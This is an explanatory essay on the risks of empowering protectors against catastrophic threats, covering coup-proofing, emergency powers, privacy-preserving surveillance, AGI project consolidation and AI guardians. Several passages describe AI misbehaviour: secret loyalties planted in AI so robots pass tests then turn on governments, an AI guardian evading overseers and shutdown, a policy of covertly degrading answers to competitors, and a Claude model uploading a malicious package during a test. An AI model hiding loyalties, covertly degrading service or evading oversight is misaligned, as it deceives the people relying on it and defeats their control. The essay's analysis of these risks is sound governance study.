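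Now suppose that ten years of research would show whether the threat is real. Waiting, and building the protector only if it is needed, gains an average of 1.25 points, minus half the extinction risk that a real threat would carry during those ten years. Waiting is therefore better if less than 1.5 of the 4 points of risk fall within the ten years. If more than that do, building the protector now is better, despite an even chance that it isn't needed.

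The example assumes that waiting produces an answer and that people could still build the protector afterwards. If the research would settle nothing, waiting only prolongs the danger. If the threat would arrive before the protector could be built, as Bostrom fears with worldwide surveillance, waiting may have the same effect as deciding against it. Waiting also loses much of its advantage if people can reliably dismantle the protector once they learn that the threat isn't real, because building it would still leave both choices open.

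People can sometimes delay the danger as well as delay empowering a protector. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems. Whoever arrived first might keep those systems forever, and a delay would give everyone more time to decide how to share them.

Limits on future rulers, by contrast, may be available only for a short time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that as long as nobody knows whether the United States or China will be ahead when AI far surpasses humans, each has reason to promise to respect the other's independence and share the benefits. Each would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

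## Would a single AI project or an AI guardian make the world safer?

Rulers have always depended on people who might disobey, like the soldiers who hesitated when South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024. AI could eventually do the work of soldiers, clerks and police officers, so a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design to overpower everyone else.

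Replacing people with AI also changes the odds that an order will fail. Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying. All ten would obey only about 3% of the time. If copies of one AI with the same 70% chance ran all ten units, they would probably all make the same choice, so the coup's chance of success would be close to 70%. But an AI trained to refuse illegal orders might have only a 1% chance of obeying, which would make it safer than the soldiers. The risk depends largely on who writes the AI's instructions and whether anyone else can check them.

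A leader who seized power this way would also have to trust the AI to give that power back. If the AI had goals of its own, the leader's coup could turn into a takeover by AI.

### One Western project or several?

Some proposals for governing AI would merge the leading American companies, and any in allied countries, into a single project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with keeping several projects.

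Companies that fear losing to a rival have a reason to neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western rival. Forethought thinks this benefit could be small. Regulation could also slow down competing projects, and competition gives companies reasons to publish safety research and expose one another's failures.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might put the United States further ahead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. A merged Western project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

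A single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, so secret loyalties would be easier to hide. The project would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the US government than several companies could. The law could require the project to sell access and publish its risk assessments, but whoever controlled it might get the law changed. It would be harder to stop companies from sharing their best systems if they had to sell them to survive.

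The last part of the comparison is the risk of theft. A trained AI model is stored as a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal. That would probably stop most thieves, but perhaps not China, which is unusually capable and would try harder.

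Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that merging AI projects into one would be good. It tentatively guesses that merging would be bad, because it has seen no convincing way to stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once the project is powerful. It thinks the number of projects matters less than how well they are run. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many private companies adapt its models and sell them.

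Forethought disagrees with people who think the high cost of training AI makes a single project inevitable. It argues that a second project can still pay for itself if total revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it.

### More projects, more chances of failure

Someone who expects AI to escape human control has more reason to favor a single project, because each project is another draw from Bostrom's urn. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that takes over, one project carries a 5% risk and five carry about 23%. More projects also raise the risk of theft, because a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded of the five sets of model weights.

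The risks from five AI projects wouldn't really be independent, since the companies use similar methods. If those methods either work for everyone or fail for everyone, five projects are no more dangerous than one. Five projects can also learn from one another's mistakes. But one company can be careless when the others are not, so more projects probably add some risk.

Forethought's guess relies on a fairly low estimate of this danger. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. They also say they have not modelled the trade-off between AI takeover and concentration of power.

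A simple model shows how much that estimate matters. Suppose that merging the projects would cut the chance of AI takeover by a quarter but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent human dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of AI takeover would otherwise be 8%, merging removes 2 points of takeover risk and adds 5 points of dictatorship risk, so it does more harm than good. If it would otherwise be 40%, merging removes 10 points and is worth it. The two effects balance at 20%, or at 10% if the dictatorship would be only half as bad as AI takeover.

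People who think AI takeover is likely can therefore favour a single project even if they fear dictators as much as Forethought does. But Forethought doubts that merging projects would cut the risk of takeover by close to a quarter, because it expects merging to intensify the race with China. If merging cut that risk by only a twentieth, the benefit would offset the added risk of dictatorship only if AI takeover were otherwise certain.

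### Conditions for a temporary coalition

If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to act as a world government. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project. A company's AI might obey only its chief executive, and a single government might become authoritarian with no partner able to object.

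MacAskill would not give every country a vote, because he thinks the United States would be unlikely to accept that and that most of the gain comes from avoiding one-person rule. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, and including the rest of the world multiplies it by only another factor of 80. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

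Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries did not get too much power. If votes followed population, a country might win control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their independence, so they would have less reason to steal the AI or attack the project. The arrangement would be temporary. MacAskill cites Intelsat as a precedent, an international satellite organization whose members had to renegotiate the interim rules it began with.

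The time limit may be the hardest condition to enforce. Rome's early dictators stepped down in a city where the other officials stayed in office and the soldiers expected to go home. Members of an AI coalition would similarly need some power of their own when the deadline came. If all the project's computers were in one country, that country's government might keep them.

Outsiders might be unable to stop a project run by a coalition of countries. MacAskill notes that other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening to withhold parts needed to make computer chips. A coalition could include the whole supply chain, which would make that threat useless. So although a coalition is better protected against one bad member, it is harder for everyone else to stop. MacAskill doesn't claim that his conditions settle whether anyone should create such a project.

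### An AI that limits other AI

People might instead give the job of protector to an AI. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", which would be somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to a worldwide surveillance system. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, and give up control within 200 years. Goertzel wanted to give people time to understand what they were building. But the Nanny would need much of the power of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, and people would have to rely on it to give up that power on schedule.

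In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) examines a more limited guardian. A constitution restricts it to a defined task, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the guardian tries to do its job. Even so, he finds that it fails four of six tests of good government if it is far more capable than the people who oversee it.

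People could not follow an AI guardian's reasoning well enough to judge whether its decisions were acceptable. They would live under a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never did. The guardian's role would also tend to grow, because legislatures would give it more of the work it did well and forgive it for exceeding its powers in a crisis. A lone guardian would also be a single point of failure. Rost thinks that independent courts might keep its role from growing, and that several AIs checking one another could provide a backup. He thinks the problems of incomprehensible reasoning and unchecked power require new political theory.

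Rost thinks that whether people could hold the guardian to account and shut it down depends partly on technical progress. An AI able to evade its overseers would accept a shutdown only if its goals led it to, or if its designers had found constraints that work however capable it becomes. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee such goals or constraints.

Rost argues that checks on such a guardian would tend to fail together. Even if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can question its governor and appoint a new one. But all the checks on a far more capable AI depend on whether its overseers can tell how well it is doing. Suppose three checks each miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, but if they always fail together, that rises to 20%.

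Part of Rost's result is true by definition, because he calls the gap in capability "radical" only when overseers can no longer judge the guardian for themselves. In practice, how relevant the result is to a particular AI depends on how close that AI is to that point. Rost also doesn't compare the guardian's failures with the threat it would guard against. A guardian that fails his tests might still lower overall risk if extinction were likely without it.

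It would take a long time to learn from experience whether the guardian was working. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that none will happen in 20 years, even without a guardian. A government could easily credit the guardian for a disaster-free period that would have happened anyway.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Some AI companies already claim a protective role, the clearest example being Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and get its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

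In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He admits that there is a tension in this strategy, because Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

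In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), one reader used illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI quickly. If the AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it this way and a 60% chance when a rival builds it, the reader argued, Anthropic would be making a mistake by stopping alone.

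This assumes that the rivals would move just as fast without Anthropic. Suppose instead that they would slow down enough without it to raise their chance from 60% to 70%. Anthropic's participation then helps only if it has a better than even chance of getting there first. If its example raised its rivals' chance to 65% even while they raced, it would need only a better than one in three chance of being first. The argument for Anthropic therefore depends on whether it improves its rivals' behaviour more than it hurries them, and nobody has measured either effect.

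The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is a bad one (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety, and that its own safety standards are still woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it would have less influence there.

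The sequel, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access, along with limits on how fast companies can develop AI, but he still opposes a complete pause.

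Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of initial training and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages. The announcement alone doesn't rule that out. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found Anthropic's models improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks much of the acceleration comes from AI itself, so later delays may need to be longer to give safety researchers the same chance to catch up.

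### The case against trusting the company

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests, and they reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

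*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating AI development, and leaders of groups that want to pause it. The signatories agree that Anthropic is not a safe company, but they clearly disagree on what should replace its strategy.

Warning about a technology while building it isn't necessarily inconsistent. Amodei argues that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the first. But every company in the race can use the same argument to justify its own work. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, so its owners have a strong financial incentive to believe that staying ahead makes everyone safer.

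Slowing down could also serve Anthropic's interests, since a slowdown that applied equally to everyone might preserve its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower pace, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic's interest doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

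### Has giving defenders a head start worked?

Anthropic has also tried to protect people by restricting access to its models. An AI that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help criminals break in. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could search important software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

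The extra protection from this head start depends on how much harm defenders can prevent before attackers get a similar tool. Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, reviews Anthropic's public records. The table combines its figures with the number of confirmed flaws from *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) and VulnCheck's count of unfixed reports, as given in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

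| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the AI as possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

As far as the records show, maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, had fixed only 217 of the flaws reported to them in seven months, or about 4%. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,866 would take about 13 years. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so defenders can't count on having anywhere near 13 years.

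The real record is probably better. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public records cover only flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without those fixes appearing in these records. Counting fixes is also a crude way to measure protection, because some flaws matter far more than others. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic this year and found evidence that attackers had used two of them.

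Even so, defenders now need more help checking and fixing flaws than finding them. VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company did not have enough people to check what its models found. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them, but VulnCheck objects that this leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

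Having more people to check and repair the flaws already found would probably add more protection now than a more capable model would. The backlog is itself a danger, because a thief who stole the unpublished findings would have a list of places to attack, much as a catalogue of asteroids could help someone choose one to aim at Earth.

The number of fixes measures only what defenders have done with the model, so it leaves out what attackers would have done with it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were still working through their backlog. The slow repairs are therefore evidence that defenders have made poor use of the restriction so far, but they are also a reason to keep it longer.

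Restricting who can use a model also doesn't prevent accidents by the company. Gangwar reports that during a cybersecurity test, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software. The danger reached the public without any outsider stealing or misusing the model.

### Who decides who gets access?

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work with the best systems. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly make its AI's answers worse when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company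 "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

In Locke's example, a soldier's superiors may order him to march up to a cannon but may not take a penny of his money. This suggests judging such policies by whether they serve to protect people. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from strangers does. Secretly giving competitors worse answers mainly serves the company, although it might also slow down a careless rival. A company that controls access for both reasons can easily describe a commercial decision as a safety measure.

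Konwinski also thinks restricting access makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, but most university researchers can't study the most advanced AI closely. He proposes a "research commons", funded by governments, donors and companies, that would give independent scientists large computers and access to the best models. He concedes it could not match the budgets of the largest companies.

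Such a commons could help expose the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, since its researchers would not work for the company they were examining. But more people could also leak or misuse a dangerous model. Someone would still have to decide whom to admit and what to keep secret, though companies that profit from those decisions would no longer make them alone.

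## Which safeguards reduce the danger, and how much protection do they cost?

A safeguard is worth having if it reduces the expected harm from the protector by more than it increases the expected harm from the threat. Most safeguards do both, because making a protector harder to misuse tends to make it slower or weaker.

In the earlier worked example, net risk was lowest, at 32.7 ten-thousandths, when the protector's capability was 1.75. A safeguard that halved the harm from that protector but reduced its capability against the threat by a tenth would lower net risk to 28.4. If the safeguard reduced that capability by a quarter instead, net risk would be 34.6, which is higher than without the safeguard.

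Safeguards also change how strong a protector should be. With the safeguard that wastes only a tenth, the best capability rises to about 2.29, with a net risk of 25.8. But if the safeguard later fails, a protector that strong produces a net risk of about 36, which is worse than a protector at 1.75 with no safeguard. So anyone who uses a safeguard to justify a stronger protector needs the safeguard to last as long as the protector does.

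### Splitting the army

Rulers who fear their own soldiers often divide them. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Coup-proofing is Quinlivan's term for what a regime does to prevent a military coup. All three gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of trusted tribes and sects, built a second army beside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another.

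A trusted group is usually too small to fill a whole army. Syria's Alawites, President Hafez al-Assad's religious minority, made up 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered about 14 per 1,000 Syrians. That might be enough to control the population, but it would leave nobody for a large army on the border. Such a regime can use the trusted group for a second army and recruit the regular army from everyone else.

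A second army can guard against a coup if it can stop disloyal troops near the capital, even if it couldn't win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between it and the capital. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had about 125,000 members in 2012, compared with 400,000 in the regular army. Brown, McMahon and Fariss (2012), in *Morsi's Potential Counterweight*, argue that this is enough to make a coup very costly. They add that replacing the regular army with the Guards would only have made the Guards the new danger.

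In 1973, Iraq's only security chief nearly succeeded in a coup, which showed the risk of relying on one guardian. The government then created more security agencies. During the war with Iran, Saddam Hussein expanded his Republican Guard from one brigade to 28, too many to fill with men from his home region. After the Gulf War, he formed a Special Republican Guard to protect him from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

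Syria's second army, the Defense Companies, also became a threat. In 1984, while Assad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat moved four of its brigades into Damascus. Assad might have lost if he hadn't had other elite units in the city, which faced Rifaat's brigades for weeks until Rifaat backed down.

Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Assad, who led the last of them, was still in power when Quinlivan wrote. Research covering many countries is less encouraging. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that dividing the security forces makes coup attempts more likely to fail, mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. But it doesn't make attempts less common, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she adds that a divided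 army makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes that the extra attempts may have another explanation she can't rule out, that rulers create new forces when they already expect trouble.

Coup-proofing that protects a ruler from a takeover can also expose everyone else to more abuse. Quinlivan observed that Iraq's security officers were loyal partly because they had taken part in the regime's crimes and could expect no mercy if it fell.

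### What a divided army loses in war

Just before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack, while Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions behind the front. The Syrian divisions that made the first assault, when they had the advantage of surprise, therefore had older tanks. Syria's T-62s later fought in a series of desperate attempts to break through.

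This example is open to dispute. Middle East Forum's *Assad's Army*, by an Israeli veteran of the war, says the Syrian army fought well in 1973 and lost mainly because Israel's reserves arrived sooner than either side expected. But statistical studies also link coup-proofing to defeat. Pilster and Böhmelt's *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011) found that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it fought. It argues that coup-proofing discourages initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (2018) found that states that coup-proof, or whose armies have a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win wars, even after adjusting for material strength and type of government.

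Dividing an army to prevent coups can weaken it in war, so whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on how likely war is. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. If dividing the army cuts the success rate to a quarter, the yearly chance of a successful coup falls from 2% to 1%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of war each year, and dividing the army raises the chance of losing that war from 40% to 60%. The yearly chance of defeat then rises by 1 percentage point, which cancels the gain if a defeat is as bad as a coup. The added risk is much smaller for a country with no likely invader.

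Countries can avoid some of the military weakness that coup-proofing causes. Saudi Arabia also had a second army, but Quinlivan found that the country routinely gave its best equipment to regular units at the front. Other countries make up for their weakness in ways that endanger their neighbours. Using data from 1970 to 2001, Brown and McMahon (2015) found that leaders who had coup-proofed their armies tended to seek alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

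Syria's regime fell in December 2024, to rebels, not a coup. After 13 years of civil war, the last offensive took 11 days, according to *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime* (Belhadj Klaz, 2024), which blames the intelligence services for the army's disintegration. Middle East Forum says Assad's son Bashar had taken the preference for Alawite commanders to a dangerous extreme. Years of fighting had also worn the army out, and its Russian and Iranian allies were busy elsewhere, so the collapse doesn't show how much coup-proofing alone contributed.

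### Emergency powers that need ever larger majorities

Time limits restrict how long a protector can use a power but don't weaken the power during the crisis. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed such limits for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The government could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. The legislature could then extend the powers for two or three months by a simple majority. Further extensions would last two months each and require 60% of the votes for the first, 70% for the second, and 80% for every one after that.

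The table shows an emergency in a legislature of 100 members, with the first extension set at two months. The figures 99 and 79 come from Ackerman's examples, and the other results are invented.

| Months since the attack | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 99 | Continues |
| 2.5 | 60 | 88 | Continues |
| 4.5 | 70 | 81 | Continues |
| 6.5 | 80 | 79 | Ends |

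In the last vote, 21 members can end an emergency even if the other 79 want it to continue. Ackerman thought this would also make governments behave better from the start, since they would soon need their opponents' votes. A legislator who feared looking weak just after an attack could support the emergency twice and then vote against continuing it.

The opposition can't judge an emergency if the government hides its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The majority would choose each chair from three opposition candidates. Each committee would report to the legislature before every vote, in secret if necessary.

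Under this safeguard, a minority could end an emergency while the danger was still real, or demand something unrelated in exchange for its votes. Ackerman answers that repeated devastating attacks would keep support above 80%. The thresholds would also fall by 10 points every two months after an emergency lapsed. The risk seems acceptable for a power such as detention without normal evidence, but the rule would be a poor one for an army that has to deter an invader for decades.

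### When one party has all the votes

Ackerman assumed that modern societies are too divided for anyone to keep 80% support for long, but one party can win that share of seats. El Salvador's September 2026 renewal received 57 votes in a 60-member legislature, which would have met all of his thresholds.

The rule would have worked better in Hungary, but only if the government could not have repealed it. Viktor Orbán's two-thirds majority could have met the 60% threshold but not the 70% one, so he would have needed opposition votes after about four and a half months. Péter Magyar's party, which won 71% of the seats in 2026, would have needed them two months later. But two-thirds of Hungary's parliament can amend the constitution, so either leader could have abolished the rule first. To prevent this, repealing the rule would have to require more votes than meeting its thresholds.

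A government can also change who is there to vote. In March 1933, the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws by itself. The 444 votes were 83% of those cast but only 69% of all seats, because the Nazis had arrested or driven away every Communist deputy and some Social Democrats. Basing the required majority on all seats, rather than votes cast, would make it less useful to keep opponents away.

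Governments may also be more likely to ignore stricter rules. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more often unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. But that finding concerns declaring an emergency, which Ackerman would let the government do alone. Under his proposal, the votes that are hardest to win come months later, when a government has more time to obey the law but also more to lose by giving up its powers.

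### Giving investigators only the answer

An investigator often has to collect thousands of facts to find the one they need. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes ways to release only that fact. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is inside.

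Misuse of the information in ordinary records is difficult to prevent for three reasons. Once people have a copy of some information, it is hard to control what they do with it. Useful facts also come bundled with others, as when someone shows a driving licence to prove their age and reveals their address. And an inspector who looks for misuse usually has to see the private information, and could misuse it too.

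Trask and colleagues divide a solution into five parts:

- **Input privacy** lets someone process information without seeing it.
- **Output privacy** stops the recipient from working backwards from the answer to the private information.
- **Input verification** shows that the information comes from a trusted source.
- **Output verification** shows that the processing was done correctly.
- **Flow governance** settles who can change the rules.

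*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) presents a system of this kind, built for a type of search the FBI has used. While hunting the bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI obtained the numbers of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks when they were robbed. Only one phone had been at all three robberies, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers, but the FBI also received everyone else's numbers.

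In the new design, several government agencies have to cooperate:

1. A central store holds each phone number in encrypted form, locked with a key from every agency. The encryption is partly random, so two copies of the same number look different.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own lock and adds a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code. The other agencies' locks keep it from reading the numbers.
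3. The agencies compare the codes and find the ones that appear in all three sets.
4. If there are more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read them. Otherwise, the agencies unlock only the matches.

A test of this safeguard on 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes. The FBI would still have found the same robber, so the safeguard reduces protection very little in this search. It reduces protection more when investigators don't know in advance what to look for, because they can no longer browse the records for ideas.

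### How narrow powers become broad ones

In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford (2017) answer critics of the design. One objection is that a compliant court could set the permitted number of matches so high that the agencies could unlock everything. They accept that this describes surveillance as it works now, but think voters could demand better. Another objection is that officials might cite the research as proof that mass surveillance is harmless, then carry it out without the encryption. Agencies that rely on phone records might also resist new networks that don't create any. Feigenbaum and Ford call these concerns reasonable, and their proposal depends on governments obeying the law.

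Dividing the keys among agencies also protects less than it appears to if they all answer to the same president, who could order them to unlock the whole store. At least one key should therefore belong to someone the president can't dismiss, such as a court or a committee led by the opposition.

A narrow search can still be unfair. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) describes a device, once imagined by Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court, that could detect cocaine on a person and nothing else. The police could still point it only at people they disliked. The article argues that such searches are reasonable only if the police conduct them evenhandedly, and that the police should arrest people only for serious misconduct.

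Even if Bostrom's wearable cameras were set to report only bomb-making, whoever controlled the software could set them to report something else. Limiting what a device can sense is therefore safer than limiting what it reports.

### Protection without a commander

Some protection gives nobody power over anyone else. To get more of it, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, especially those that don't depend on a central authority. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that if attacking is easier than defending, there is a constant risk of either catastrophe or somebody "positioning themselves as a protector" and staying at the top permanently; better defences reduce both risks.

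He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the new virus within a day of scientists publishing its genetic sequence. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus and stay at home if they are infected. Together with the filters, these precautions are enough to end the outbreak without a lockdown order.

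A small calculation shows why even imperfect filters could help so much. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. After ten rounds of infection, one case has led to about 9,500 new cases in the latest round. If clean air halves the spread, the number is about 9. If masks and staying at home then cut the spread by another 28%, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. (This ignores people becoming immune.)

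Air filters and secure software lower the harm from a threat while adding very little harm from a protector, because a filter can't be used to arrest anyone and secure software is as useful to a government's critics as to the government. The main question is therefore whether they are worth their price. They also keep working if the authorities make a mistake. Buterin points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and that compulsory vaccination caused a political backlash.

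Passive protection is hard to pay for because a company can't easily charge everyone who benefits from an open vaccine or safer free software. Buterin wants new ways for large groups to fund such work. Otherwise, people may buy too little passive protection and then turn to a powerful protector when a crisis comes.

### Threats that filters and vaccines can't stop

Passive protection is no use against a nuclear explosion, an invading army or a large asteroid. Clean air doesn't stop a disease that spreads through food or insects, and a vaccine that takes weeks may come too late for a germ that kills in days. Secure software doesn't help if an attacker bribes an employee who has the password. Passive protection would also have done little for Salvadorans living on streets controlled by gangs.

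Buterin accepts that fast progress in AI may not leave enough time to build defences. The criticism he found most compelling was that people would then also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He would start by making users, and to some extent companies, legally liable for the damage their AI does. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years.

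In one version of this plan, every industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The signatures would apply to all chips or none, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured country. This protector's power would be very narrow, since it could stop everyone's large computers but couldn't use them against anyone.

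Any of the three bodies could still misuse its power to stop the chips. If each had a 1% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 3% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make needless shutdowns much rarer, but two bodies could then keep the chips running while the third warned of a disaster. Buterin calls his measures temporary, because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later.

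### What has to come first

A protector that is already strong can punish people who try to restrain it, as the Praetorians punished Pertinax. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) describes a significant risk that an army will retaliate when a dictator divides it, and cites research suggesting that success depends on timing. De Bruin's finding about new forces is consistent with this. A country that wants a second force should therefore establish it before greatly strengthening the first.

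Passive protection can come first, because there is no commander to resist it and it reduces how strong the protector needs to be. The next step is to set permanent limits on what the protector can do, such as which records it won't collect and who outside the government will hold a key. These limits are much easier to set while engineers are still designing a system than after an agency depends on it. Expiry dates and opposition-led oversight should become law before the first emergency, while no party knows whether it will be in power when one comes. It is reasonably safe to add capability only after these safeguards are in place, preferably in steps small enough to reverse.

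The safeguards also differ in what they need if the protector stops cooperating.

| Safeguard | What it needs if the protector resists |
|---|---|
| Clean air, vaccines and secure software | Supplies and repairs from people the protector doesn't control |
| Divided keys | One key holder who refuses to help or deletes the key |
| A second armed force | Soldiers willing to oppose the protector |
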